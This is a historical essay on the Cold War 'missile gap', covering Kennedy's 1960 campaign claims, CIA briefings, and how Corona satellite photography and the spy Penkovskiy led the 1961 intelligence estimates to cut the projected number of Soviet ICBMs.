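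By then the published forecasts had come down a long way. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* reported that there was no gap yet, because neither side had a significant number of ICBMs. It forecast about 100 Soviet missiles and 72 American ones by mid-1961, and 400 to 500 Soviet missiles and 200 to 250 American ones by mid-1963. The secret joint forecast for mid-1963 was 350 to 450 Soviet launchers. Time's readers in 1960 therefore had a fair idea of the agencies' estimates, although those estimates were wrong.

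### Four Democratic senators

Symington, Lyndon Johnson and Kennedy all wanted the Democratic nomination in 1960. Symington, who had already disputed the CIA's count of Soviet missile tests, knew the most about the subject. Johnson, the majority leader, ran the Senate's investigations of American preparedness, which publicized the issue. But The Spectator reported that he let the Senate confirm Thomas Gates as Secretary of Defense once somebody had convinced him that Gates's lower figures were objective. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington had warned in January 1958 that Soviet ICBMs would threaten SAC's bases in the United States in 1959 or 1960.

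Kennedy was running for re-election in Massachusetts that summer. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, praised the other three for their work and warned of "the years of the gap", from 1960 to 1964. He took the idea from James Gavin, a lieutenant general who had directed the Army's research. Kennedy said that during those years the Soviet Union would have several times as many missiles as the United States and might be able to destroy most of the American bombers and missiles in a surprise attack.

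Kennedy offered a formula for judging the danger by comparing two sums. The first combined Soviet striking power, Soviet air defences and the vulnerability of American forces. The second combined American retaliatory power, American defences and the vulnerability of the Soviet Union. The United States was safe if the first sum was no greater than the second. Kennedy admitted that this was oversimplified, and nobody could add the quality of a radar network to a number of bombers. But the formula was a better way to judge the danger than comparing numbers of missiles, and Albert Wohlstetter made a similar argument in *Foreign Affairs* five months later. Its weak point was the figure for Soviet striking power, which Kennedy accepted on trust.

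Kennedy expected the Soviet Union to use its missiles as a shield for small wars, subversion and blackmail of American allies, as he had argued that January in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the Woman's Club, Richmond, Virginia* (1958). He thought this more likely than a Soviet attack. He wanted more tanker aircraft, faster work on the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, and enough transport planes to fight limited wars. He blamed Eisenhower for fitting strategy to the budget instead of the budget to strategy. He said it was already too late to prevent the gap, which new weapons could close only by 1964. Intentionally or not, this was a convenient claim for a future candidate, because nobody in 1958 could disprove a danger predicted to begin in 1960.

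### Why Eisenhower did not show his evidence

Eisenhower answered publicly that American bombers made up for any shortage of missiles. "I say it isn't a 'gap'", he told reporters on 27 August 1958, and his administration repeated the argument in 1959. It was a good reply to people who counted only missiles, but not to Phillips or Wohlstetter, who worried that Soviet missiles would destroy the bombers before they took off.

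In private, Eisenhower doubted the forecasts. He remembered how the bomber gap had turned out, and Goodpaster recalled him asking repeatedly, "what do they base this on?" But he could not easily share his reasons. The U-2 had photographed many of the places where missiles might be, and the plane was one of the government's most closely guarded secrets. Fred Kaplan told an audience at the JFK Library that nobody in Congress knew about it. To use the photographs, Eisenhower would have had to admit that he was sending spy planes over the Soviet Union.

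The U-2 photographs would not have settled the matter anyway because, as Day points out in *Of myths and missiles*, Air Force generals could always say that the missiles were in areas the U-2 had not covered. Secrecy cannot fully explain Eisenhower's problem, since the Soviet Union exposed the U-2 in May 1960, six months before the election. The harder problem was that his own intelligence agencies still forecast a Soviet lead. Declaring that no gap was coming would have contradicted an estimate that Dulles had approved, and with so many leaks the press would probably have found out.

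The agency was in an uncomfortable position too. Howard Stoertz told Helgerson that the estimates were frightening enough to help people who wanted a new administration. Eisenhower sent Goodpaster to meet Dulles and Symington and find out what was behind the dispute. Stoertz said Dulles had his staff prepare a chart "to prove we had not cooked the books for the election".

### What Kennedy was told

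Kennedy won the nomination in July 1960, with Johnson as his running mate. On 18 July Eisenhower offered both men intelligence briefings. The information would be for their personal knowledge only, but accepting it would not restrict what they could discuss in public.

Dulles briefed Kennedy alone at Hyannis Port, Massachusetts, on 23 July, for a little over two hours. He described the meeting in a letter to Eisenhower, which Day quotes. They covered Soviet missiles and long-range bombers, nuclear testing, Berlin, Cuba and the Congo, among other subjects. After they discussed the missiles, Kennedy asked how "we ourselves stood in the missile race". Dulles replied that the Defense Department was the competent authority.

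This exchange matters because a gap is a comparison between two forces, and Dulles would discuss only the Soviet one. His letter does not include the Soviet figures he gave. Helgerson, who worked from the CIA's files, writes that Dulles stuck very closely to the National Intelligence Estimates. The February estimate was still in force, because the agencies did not approve its successor until 1 August, nine days after the briefing.

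Kennedy asked to see Gates, who could have told him about American forces. The White House refused at first. Dulles urged it at least twice to agree, once in person with Eisenhower, and by the end of August it had approved a briefing. According to popular accounts, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and SAC also briefed Kennedy that summer. SAC's officers probably did not tell him that the gap was false, because their figures for Soviet missiles were higher than even the Air Force's.

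Kennedy's second meeting with Dulles, on 19 September, lasted about half an hour. A Kennedy aide had arranged it by telephone only two days before, and other visitors were waiting when Dulles arrived at the senator's house in Georgetown. Dulles's memorandum lists several trouble spots and the Soviet space programme, but not the size of the Soviet missile force. Kennedy did ask about a book by General John Medaris, who had criticised the government for failing to replace the U-2 with a better aircraft or a satellite. The first successful Corona satellite had returned its film a month earlier, but Dulles answered only in general terms. He wrote to Goodpaster on 25 September that he would say no more on the subject unless he was told to.

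On 2 November Dulles's deputy, Charles Cabell, flew to California with a memorandum on crises that might break out before the election. On 18 November, ten days after the vote, Dulles and his head of covert operations, Richard Bissell, met Kennedy in Palm Beach. Eisenhower had approved telling Kennedy about reconnaissance satellites, according to the National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*, an earlier edition of Helgerson's chapter. Bissell remembered spending most of the time on plans for Cuba.

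### What Kennedy said in the campaign

In February 1960 Kennedy told the Senate that the country faced "a gap on which we are gambling with our survival". Day suggested comparing Kennedy's speeches before and after the July briefing to see if he toned down his claims. The speeches that survive in print give little sign that he did. On 26 August, in *Speech of Senator John F. Kennedy, VFW Convention, Detroit, MI* (1960), he congratulated veterans for calling for stronger defences after hearing "a series of rosy reassurances". In October he read the American Legion a warning from General Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief of staff, that "we are now threatened with a missile gap". In another campaign speech he said that the Soviet Union would soon be "outproducing us two or three to one in the field of missiles".

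Kennedy usually placed the missile gap in the near future. "By '61-2-3 they will be outnumbering us in missiles", he said in his last television debate with Richard Nixon, on 21 October. He made the same prediction for the early 1960s on NBC's *Meet the Press*, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* records. Symington was less careful and declared that "a very substantial missile gap does exist".

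Some newspapers later played down how much Kennedy had used the issue. A writer in the *Christian Science Monitor* recalled that he had mentioned the missile gap very sparingly and had talked mostly about vulnerability. Symington (1962), in *Where the Missile Gap Went*, counted nine speeches with the warning among the campaign speeches that had been reprinted.

### Did he know it was false?

Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that CIA briefers told Kennedy during the campaign that there was no gap, and that Eisenhower told him again the day before the inauguration. Day also rejects the story that Kennedy was kept uninformed, but he thinks the evidence was uncertain enough that Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force.

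The documents fit Day's account much better, at least for the period before the election. If Dulles followed the February estimate, he told Kennedy to expect 140 to 200 Soviet launchers in mid-1961. Time expected the United States to have 72 missiles by then, which would give the Soviets a lead of between two and almost three to one, the ratio Kennedy used. He did not need the Air Force's figures to reach it. The estimate also supported his warning about a surprise attack, since the agencies had described 1961 as the Soviet Union's best opportunity. Gerald Ford, then a Republican congressman who heard Dulles's briefings to the House, remembered them as "the most scary picture possible" and said he had not believed it.

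Kennedy could have found better news in the estimate of 1 August, in which the Army and the Navy projected too few Soviet launchers for a gap in mid-1961 or mid-1963. But Dulles supported a projection of twice as many launchers for 1963, and there is no record that he discussed the new estimate with Kennedy in September.

Kennedy still deserves some blame. He had heard in July that the forecasts were disputed, or could have worked it out from Gates's public testimony in January, yet he presented them to voters as close to fact. He also left out Gates's argument that a Soviet surprise attack would be irrational even if the Soviets led in missiles. The Arms Control Association article quotes a judgment that he "chose to believe the Air Force numbers" over what officials told him. That is probably a fair description of his general attitude, though the officials' numbers also showed a gap. Kaplan,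 who is hard on almost everyone else involved, told the JFK Library audience he thought Kennedy had believed as a candidate that the United States was behind. Symington said the same in 1962, but he was also defending his own record.

### Whether it decided the election

Kennedy beat Nixon by about 113,000 votes out of nearly 69 million. An opinion article on the History News Network calls Kennedy's hawkishness on defence, including his stance on the missile gap, decisive in such a close race. The publisher's summary of *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (Preble, 2004) likewise says that he owed his victory largely to exploiting the issue.

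With a margin this small, though, almost anything that helped Kennedy a little could have been decisive, including the recession, the television debates and the votes of his fellow Catholics. To credit the missile gap with his victory, one would need polls showing that it won him more voters than it lost him, and that those voters would not have supported him anyway. This would be hard to establish even with good polling, because the gap was one example in Kennedy's broader message that the country had stagnated under Eisenhower and that he would get it moving again. In the last debate he mocked Nixon for telling Khrushchev that America led in colour television, which Kennedy said was "not as important as rocket thrust".

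Nixon also used Soviet secrecy in his campaign. He attacked Kennedy for suggesting that the United States should have apologised for the U-2 flight, and said the country must not allow "an intelligence gap". Some voters who were worried about Soviet missiles may well have preferred the vice-president for his greater experience. *Presidential Elections a Perilous Time for U S*, a study that includes a chapter on 1960, considers it unlikely that an intelligence assessment has ever decided a presidential election. The missile gap probably helped Kennedy, but nobody has shown that he would have lost without it.

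### McNamara's briefing and the "myth"

In his final message to Congress, in January 1961, Eisenhower said that the bomber gap "was always a fiction" and that the missile gap "shows every sign of being the same". Less than a month later, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense seemed to agree with him.

Robert McNamara, who had been president of Ford before coming to the Pentagon, invited defence reporters to his office on 6 February. According to Reeves, McNamara thought the conversation was off the record, but the reporters could print what he said as long as they did not name him. Accounts of his words differ. In Reeves's version, he said there was no missile gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. In the version in Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, published that month, he said the Soviet Union probably had no more ICBMs than the United States then, but might move ahead in the next three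 years. If Time is right, he was describing current forces and had not withdrawn the forecast. The headlines did not make this distinction. The *New York Times* reported that a Kennedy defence study had found no evidence of a missile gap.

After the White House spent an hour and a half deciding what to say, the press secretary, Pierre Salinger, told reporters that the stories were "absolutely wrong", because the administration had not finished its study. On 8 February Kennedy said it would be premature to judge whether there was a gap. Reeves calls this a lie. Kennedy certainly had a political reason to delay, but the agencies had not yet replaced the August estimate, so the official forecast still supported his statement. Salinger's denial is harder to defend, since McNamara had said much of what the newspapers reported.

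Republicans were delighted. Their national committee's newspaper called the missile gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign", and Everett Dirksen, the party's leader in the Senate, wrote to McNamara for details of the briefing. By the end of the year the administration was asserting American superiority as firmly as Eisenhower had. Cordry, a reporter for United Press International, reminded readers that Democrats had written in their platform that "our military position today is measured in terms of gaps", and expected a fight over it in the 1962 elections.

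McNamara came to call the gap a myth. In a magazine interview that a CIA memorandum (1962) summarised for the agency's leaders, he blamed it on "incomplete intelligence". In a conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded in the Oval Office, McNamara said more harshly that "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon" had created the myth and that it had done the nation great harm. Kennedy joked that he was one of the people who had spread it, "a patriotic and misguided man", and the others laughed. He then suggested that the Eisenhower administration had helped to spread it too, and the three-to-one ratio had indeed come from Eisenhower's own Secretary of Defense.

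On the same tape, Kennedy wondered whether somebody could analyse the story of the missile gap, since it was "bound to be of historic interest". Officials wrote a memorandum on the subject in 1963, probably because of his interest. Kaplan took his late dates for the forecast of 500 missiles from that memorandum.

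## 1960–1961: how Corona and a spy ended the missile gap

When Robert McNamara briefed reporters in February 1961, American analysts had not confirmed any Soviet ICBM base outside the test range, and the official forecast was still the one from August 1960. The intelligence agencies abandoned that forecast in two steps, in June and September 1961. Their best new evidence came from Corona, the first American photographic spy satellite. They also learned from a disaster at the Soviet test range, from the new missiles tested there afterwards, and from a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British.

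### A satellite that returned its film

Corona grew out of a larger Air Force programme, whose planners wanted to scan photographs in orbit and radio them to the ground. Two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, doubted that a satellite of the 1950s could transmit enough detail. As the National Reconnaissance Office's *CORONA* describes, they met Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's U-2 programme, at the White House in December 1957. They agreed on the simpler method of dropping the exposed film back to Earth in a capsule. Eisenhower approved the plan on 7 February 1958. Newspapers had already written about the Air Force programme, so the government formally cancelled the film-return satellite and restarted it in secret under Bissell. Kenneth Greer, in a history that the CIA (1995) declassified, writes that the cancellation infuriated the contractors, and that only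 a few of their staff then learned the truth.

Bissell had to choose between two cameras. Fairchild offered one with a six-inch focal length, in a satellite that would spin as it flew, sweeping the camera across the ground. Itek, a young company with roots at Boston University, offered one with a 24-inch focal length, in a satellite that always faced the Earth. An object's size on film is proportional to the focal length, so from the same height, objects would appear four times as large on Itek's film as on Fairchild's. Holding a satellite steady was harder than letting it spin, but Bissell chose Itek, mainly for the extra detail.

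The images were still tiny. From 120 miles up, a 24-inch lens photographs the ground at a scale of about 1 to 317,000. The smallest objects the first cameras could distinguish were roughly 40 feet across and took up 0.04 millimetres of film.

A long lens normally has a narrow view, which would have been a serious drawback in photographing a country as large as the Soviet Union. Itek's lens therefore swung from side to side, at right angles to the direction of flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* gives the sweep as 70 degrees. The camera also compensated for the satellite's forward motion, which would have blurred the picture. Over the life of the programme, the average photograph covered a strip about 10 miles by 120, according to the National Reconnaissance Office.

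A Thor rocket launched each satellite southwards from the California coast, so that the wreckage of a failed launch would fall into the Pacific. The satellite flew close to both poles while the Earth turned underneath it. During each orbit of about 95 minutes, the ground at Moscow's latitude moved more than 900 miles, so a one-day flight photographed separate strips of ground with wide gaps between them. At the end of the flight, the satellite released its capsule while flying south past Alaska. The capsule slowed, fell into the atmosphere and opened a parachute near Hawaii, where an aircraft trailing hooks was supposed to catch it in mid-air.

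For a year and a half, hardly any of this worked. The launches began early in 1959 and were publicly known as Discoverer, a series of scientific flights, one of which carried mice. Rockets failed, a satellite tumbled, a parachute tore, and on several flights the film became brittle in the vacuum of space and broke. The National Reconnaissance Office counts twelve failures in a row. Bissell called it "a most heartbreaking business". He explained that after a bad test flight of an aircraft, engineers could talk to the pilot or examine the machine, but a satellite never came back, so his engineers had to work out the fault from its radio signals. If the next satellite failed in the same way, they knew they had guessed wrong.

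The thirteenth satellite, launched on 10 August 1960, carried no film, but its capsule came back safely. Two days later the *New York Times* pointed out that the same technique could return photographs from reconnaissance satellites, so few careful readers can have believed the scientific cover story.

### The flight of August 1960

Discoverer XIV took off on 18 August with 20 pounds of film. It circled the Earth 17 times and made seven passes over the Soviet Union and its allies. The next day, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Discoverer 14 changed the face of reconnaissance*, the crew of an Air Force C-119 transport saw the capsule's parachute 360 miles south-west of Honolulu and caught the capsule in the air. Bird and Bird write that this flight produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together.

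The National Reconnaissance Office puts the area photographed at 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, while the editor of the CIA volume puts it at one million, including parts of Eastern Europe. The smaller figure may leave out ground under cloud. On these figures, the satellite had photographed between a tenth and a fifth of the country in a day.

Analysts could not expect to see a missile on its pad at a resolution of 40 feet, but they could hope to recognise the railway spurs, roads, storage buildings and clearings that an ICBM base needed, spread over many square miles. In the August film they found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites, but no direct evidence of ICBM deployment.

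The missile estimate took thirteen months to collapse after this flight, not the month or less that some popular accounts give, partly because Corona remained unreliable. Only 12 of its first 30 missions between 1960 and 1962 were productive, by the CIA editor's count. The next film to show anything important about ICBMs came back in December 1960 and covered Plesetsk, one of the suspected sites. The CIA's missile task force, under Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, wrote a detailed study of Plesetsk as a possible ICBM site.

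The agencies that believed in a large Soviet force repeated their views in a general estimate that same December. They had some reason to, because the satellites had still not covered most of the country, and the one likely base they had photographed was some evidence of deployment.

### The explosion at Tyura Tam

On 25 October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the new Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash the day before. American analysts already knew that something strange had happened at the Tyura Tam test range. They later established that an unusual number of aircraft had flown there from Moscow and Dnepropetrovsk, a Ukrainian city where the Soviet Union built missiles. The range then stopped work for three months. Over the following months, secret sources reported an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds of people, including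 important officials.

According to Parkinson and Potter, the CIA slowly worked out that the missile that exploded was a new type, the SS-7, rather than the SS-6, and that it had been about to make its first test flight. Soviet engineers fired the SS-7 on 2 February and 3 March 1961, and on 9 April they tested another new type, the SS-8. The Soviet Union was thus developing two replacements for the SS-6, the missile on which the Americans had based their forecasts.

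In the first four months of 1961, American stations tracked ten Soviet ICBM firings, more than in the whole of 1960, but only six reached the target area in Kamchatka. Until then, about 80% of the missiles had flown properly after launch. In June the agencies offered several explanations for the drop. Engineers might have redesigned parts of the old missile, inexperienced crews might have been practising with it, or some of the firings might have involved a new missile. The agencies considered a new missile only a possibility and did not expect one to be in service until about 1963. The CIA finished its memorandum on the disaster on 25 September 1961, four days after the agencies approved the estimate that ended the missile gap.

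### Colonel Penkovskiy

Oleg Penkovskiy was a colonel in the GRU, the intelligence directorate of the Soviet General Staff. He made contact with the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. In a report of 16 May 1961, the CIA recorded his view that the missile gap was a hoax. Penkovskiy said Khrushchev wanted the world to think he already had a tremendous ICBM programme, when it was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the state could direct the whole economy to building them.

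This was the first report from a well-placed Soviet source that contradicted the forecasts, and it was correct on both points. But the analysts had good reasons not to rely on it alone. Penkovskiy was passing on what senior officers had told him, and "practically nonexistent" is hard to convert into a number of launchers. He was also a new source, and an intelligence service has to consider that a volunteer may be repeating what his own government wants it to hear.

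Penkovskiy's report seems to have reached the June estimate only as a footnote. There the agencies cited an unnamed source with a good record on military matters, who said that senior Soviet missile officers dismissed the "hundreds" of ICBMs as "idle talk" for the present. The wording is so close to Penkovskiy's report that he was almost certainly the source. In the main text, the agencies gave more weight to Khrushchev's own words. In late 1960 he had privately told officials of allied Communist countries that 300 missiles would be enough to destroy the United States, and the agencies took this as evidence that he was thinking about a force of that size.

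Inlow, by contrast, realised when he read Penkovskiy's first report that the evidence for ICBM production and deployment "really hadn't been much" after three years of urgent searching. Parkinson and Potter judge that Penkovskiy's testimony could not have closed the missile gap alone, but gave some support to an argument that had been close to heresy.

Penkovskiy's documents were probably more useful in the long run than his remark about the hoax. He went on spying until August 1962 and supplied about 5,000 pages in Russian, many of them photographed at a headquarters for missiles and artillery. They included a top-secret journal of the missile forces, from which analysts learned how missile units were organised and what they did at each level of readiness. Most of the material arrived too late to affect the 1961 estimates.

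### June 1961: 50 to 100 launchers

The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (NIE 11-8-61), which the agencies approved on 7 June 1961, estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers and would have 150 to 300 in mid-1963. Ten months earlier, Allen Dulles had expected 400 by mid-1963.

The agencies explained how they had reached these figures in a long annex, which the CIA has published separately. Of about 100 areas that analysts had examined, they still suspected about a dozen and had confirmed none. They thought the Soviet Union would group its launchers in complexes of four or six, and they had reasonably good evidence for two to four complexes, or 8 to 24 launchers. They then assumed that they had missed most of the force and that 10 to 15 complexes existed. They based this on "our sense of the tempo of the program" and on a judgment about how much their search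 was likely to overlook.

Most of the estimate was therefore an allowance for bases that nobody had seen. This allowance was reasonable while the analysts had seen so little of the country. It also meant that the estimate could fall quickly once they saw more, without anyone having to disprove a particular report.

The annex also contains indirect evidence that the ICBM force was small. Analysts had recently discovered that Soviet missile troops used false addresses in their personal telegrams to hide where they were stationed, and only a few of these addresses seemed to be connected with ICBMs. But a single large plant could have made 200 to 300 ICBMs by mid-1961, so the agencies concluded that the construction of launch sites now limited how fast the force could grow.

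The dissents were as far apart as ever. The Army and the Navy put the current force at "a few" launchers, arguing, much as Inlow had in 1960, that American intelligence would have noticed a major construction effort. The State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, estimated 75 to 125 launchers. He also wanted the agencies to print the largest number the Soviet Union could possibly have, which he put at 200. This would have brought back the capability estimate that Thomas Gates had abandoned in January 1960, but alongside the probable figure, not in place of it.

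Air Force Intelligence estimated at least 120 launchers. It counted six areas with reasonably good evidence of deployment and about 20 more under investigation. Its chief conceded that some of these might be mistakes but said that "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", so by his reasoning, ruling out sites would not lower the estimate.

### September 1961: 10 to 25 launchers

The agencies had written the June estimate without that summer's photographs. Corona film from June and July showed two ICBM complexes under construction. One was at Yur'ya, north-east of Moscow, which Francis Gary Powers had been on his way to photograph when the Soviet Union shot him down. The other was near Kostroma, where nobody had suspected a base.

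Analysts could recognise the new complexes because they closely resembled a prototype at Tyura Tam. The Soviet Union had been building a pair of simple launch pads there since 1959, with missile assembly buildings nearby, and the United States had photographed the work. The pads were much less massive than those for the SS-6, and missiles apparently reached them by road from the assembly buildings. Analysts could now connect this prototype with the SS-7.

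In early September Laurence Hyland's panel of outside experts met again. Two years earlier it had allowed for as many as 500 Soviet missiles. Its members now thought there might be up to 50 launch pads in use or under construction, with no more than 25 operational. They advised the agencies to downgrade the Soviet ICBM threat substantially.

On 21 September, three and a half months after their last estimate, the agencies issued a new one, NIE 11-8/1-61, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They put the current force at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers and did not expect it to grow much in the months ahead. At the low end, the Soviet Union could fire only from Tyura Tam and one other base, perhaps Plesetsk. The high end allowed for a few finished bases that the satellites had missed. In June the agencies had thought that Soviet missiles might already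 be able to attack all of SAC's operational bases. Now they considered the ICBM force a grave danger to some American cities but only a limited threat to American nuclear forces. Most of the Soviet ability to attack the United States still lay in bombers and submarine missiles.

| Estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1961, joint | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
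| June 1961, Army and Navy | a few | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961, joint | 10–25 | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Later count | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The joint forecast for mid-1963 was the first in the missile-gap years with a range that included the number later analysis established. The agencies made it in a new way, by counting construction sites. For the high figure, they assumed that eight complexes of eight launchers were already under construction and that work on four more would begin by the end of the year. Those 96 launchers plus an existing force of 25 made 121, which they rounded to 125. For the low figure, they assumed eight complexes in all, or 64 launchers, and an existing force of 10. A complex took about 18 months to two years to build, so almost anything that would be ready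 by mid-1963 had to be under construction by the end of 1961. The agencies declined to give a number for any later date.

American analysts did not expect the Soviet SS-7 missile force to grow substantially until the second half of 1962. This was a little late, as the force had 38 launchers by the middle of that year.

The Air Force still dissented, though it had cut its own figure for mid-1961 by more than half. It argued that the SS-6 had flown early and well, so the Soviet Union must have deployed a substantial number and would keep deploying it until the new missiles were ready. Four days after the agencies approved the top-secret estimate, Joseph Alsop, who had once published a forecast of 2,000 Soviet ICBMs, told his readers that the maximum was now "well under 50".

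### The missiles aimed at Europe

The estimate for medium-range missiles hardly changed. In June the agencies had estimated that the Soviet Union would very soon have 250 to 300 launchers for them, and in September they repeated that figure with much more confidence. Satellite photographs had shown about 50 launch sites with some 200 pads, in a belt from the Baltic to southern Ukraine. From there the missiles could reach NATO targets from Norway to Turkey. About three-quarters of the sites looked finished or nearly so.

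The agencies had wrongly expected the Soviet Union to put these weapons in mobile units that would drive to their firing positions in a crisis. The photographs showed fixed sites in woodland. But the agencies' estimate of the quantity was sound, and it rested on much more evidence than the ICBM forecast did, including years of test flights at Kapustin Yar and information on production and training. As with the Bison and Badger bombers, the Soviet Union had built mainly for targets nearer home.

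### How the analysts inferred that the missiles were absent

Bird and Bird say the real problem of the missile gap was proving a negative, since only complete coverage could have shown for certain that the missiles were not there. In September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of just over half the areas where ICBM bases were most likely. They listed five confirmed or possible complexes, at Yur'ya, Plesetsk, Verkhnyaya Salda, Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma.

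Seeing half the area was enough to rule out a very large force. Suppose the Soviet Union had 200 launchers, the number that had worried the agencies in 1960, in 25 complexes of eight. If each complex had an even chance of lying in the area the analysts had seen, they should have found 12 or 13. The chance of finding exactly *k* of the 25 is C(25, *k*)/2²⁵, where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* complexes from 25. Adding the cases from zero to five shows that the chance of finding five or fewer is 68,406 in 33,554,432, or about 0.2%.

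This result depends on several conditions. The first is that the complexes were placed independently. Air Force Intelligence had argued in June that the Soviet Union would put several complexes in each deployment area so they could share maintenance and supplies. If the 25 complexes stood in five clusters of five, and the analysts saw either all or none of each cluster, they would find five or fewer complexes only if they saw at most one cluster. The chance of that is 6 in 32, or 19%.

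The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise every complex they photograph. If camouflage, cloud or poor resolution hid half of them, the chance of finding any given complex would fall from 50% to 25%, and the chance of finding five or fewer would rise to 38%. The size of a complex matters less. If each had 12 launchers, which the agencies had considered possible in June, there would be only about 17 complexes, and the chance of finding five or fewer would be 7%.

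There was good evidence that the Soviet Union was not hiding its bases successfully. The satellites had found about 50 medium-range sites, which were smaller than the ICBM complexes and also stood among trees. If the Soviets could hide dozens of ICBM complexes from Corona, they should have been able to hide these sites too. Clustering is harder to dismiss, but the five known complexes were far apart, and two were in places analysts had not suspected, so the satellites were not finding bases only where analysts had been told to look.

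Even old photographs were useful. A base ready to fire in September 1961 must have been under construction since about the beginning of 1960, so it would have been visible in any Corona picture of the site.

The same arithmetic shows why the Air Force could still defend an estimate of 50 launchers. That force would fill only about six complexes, and the analysts would almost certainly have found five or fewer. A stricter test counts only finished bases, because the dispute was about missiles that were ready to fire. The agencies named only Plesetsk as perhaps operational. If six finished complexes existed, the chance of finding no more than one was 7 in 64, or 11%. For 100 launchers in 12 finished complexes, it was 0.3%. The photographs therefore made the Air Force's new figure unlikely but still possible, and were much stronger evidence against its June figure.

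### Why the Soviet Union built so few SS-6 launchers

The SS-6 flew well but was impractical as a weapon. Soviet engineers had designed it when nuclear warheads were still heavy, and it was about twice the size of the American Atlas. Its very cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so each launcher needed storage for at least five large railway tank cars of it. Crews had to assemble and check the missile in permanent buildings at the site, lift it with heavy equipment and guide it by radio from the ground. Each of the two big pads at Tyura Tam took about two years to build.

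An attacker could also destroy such a site easily, since it was too large to put underground and hard to hide for long. The first version of the missile had a range of only about 5,000 nautical miles, so it could reach most of the United States only from the far north-west of the Soviet Union or from the Far East. The climate in the north-west made building difficult, and both regions were relatively exposed to Western attack. Engineers tested a version with a range of 7,000 miles in 1960, but by then the SS-7 was almost ready. The SS-7 was smaller, needed far less equipment on the ground, and used liquid fuel that could stay in the missile.

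In September 1961 the agencies inferred that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few SS-6s and to speed up work on the next generation of missiles. Bird and Bird report that the SS-6 went to a single operational base. The abandoned construction at Polyarnyy Ural may have been the start of another. If the agencies had the date right, Soviet leaders chose a small force at about the time American forecasts peaked.

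American analysts had taken the continued test flights of the SS-6 as a sign that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely, and Parkinson and Potter call those flights the strongest evidence available at the time. But the same rocket also launched Soviet spacecraft, and did so long after it had ceased to matter as a weapon, so the Soviet Union had reasons to keep improving it whether or not it meant to build many launch sites.

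Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who worked on American nuclear war plans and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, has said that the September 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four ICBMs. The estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, records the Air Force's figure of about 50, and never counts the force as four. Four is the later count in Parkinson and Potter's history, which draws on years of further evidence. Ellsberg was probably right about how many launchers the Soviet Union had, but the agencies did not know it at the time.

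## 1961–1967: effects on American forces and Soviet policy

When the agencies gave up the missile-gap forecasts in September 1961, the United States already had 600 Minuteman missiles on order, and it went on to build 1,000. The Minuteman was a solid-fuelled ICBM kept in an underground concrete silo, where it was much harder to destroy than a bomber on a runway. The United States also built 41 Polaris submarines, which carried a total of 656 missiles.

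The government had chosen some of these weapons before anyone spoke of a missile gap, and it bought others after the estimates no longer showed one, so the mistaken forecasts do not explain all of these purchases.

### Orders before, during and after the gap

The extra B-52 money of 1956 was a direct response to the bomber alarm. The missile programs are harder to attribute to the missile gap, because Eisenhower's administration had started work on the Atlas ICBM and on Polaris before Sputnik flew. After Sputnik, it sped up both and added the Minuteman, and NATO agreed to put American medium-range missiles in Europe.

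Robert McNamara first reviewed the defence budget in early 1961, while the August 1960 forecast was still in force. In his review, which the State Department has since published, he proposed adding about $2 billion to a budget of nearly $42 billion, with just over half of the increase going to strategic forces and air defence. He wanted Polaris submarines sooner and enough factory capacity to double Minuteman production if necessary. His stated reason was that the bombers were vulnerable. They stood on about 60 unprotected bases, and two-thirds of the aircraft were not on alert. He wrote that deterrence did not depend on comparing numbers of missiles "except in a most indirect way".

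That was a better argument than the one the Democrats had used in the campaign, but it still depended partly on the estimates. The bases were exposed, but the Soviets had only four launchers, so the urgency came largely from the forecast of Soviet forces.

On 28 March Kennedy sent Congress the changes. According to *Missile Hearings* (1961), he dropped the last two planned squadrons of Titan, a large liquid-fuelled ICBM, and postponed a version of the Minuteman that would travel on trains. In their place he added three squadrons of 50 Minutemen each, based in silos. If those 150 are part of the 600 on order that autumn, the final force of 1,000 consisted of about 450 missiles planned under Eisenhower, 150 added while the official forecast was still high, and 400 added after it had collapsed.

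The table shows the two sides' forces in the middle of each year.

| Year | US ICBMs | US Polaris missiles | US heavy bombers | Soviet ICBM launchers | Soviet heavy bombers and tankers | Soviet ballistic-missile submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 12 | 0 | – | 4 | – | – |
| 1961 | 42 | 80 | 595 | 4 | about 150 | about 20 |
| 1962 | 126 | 96 | 710 | 38 | – | – |
| 1963 | 363 | 144 | 710 | 91 | 180–205 | about 50 |
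| 1964 | 849 | 288 | 710 | 205–235 | – | – |
| 1965 | 999 | 480 | 710 | 250–350 | 170–200 | 55–65 |

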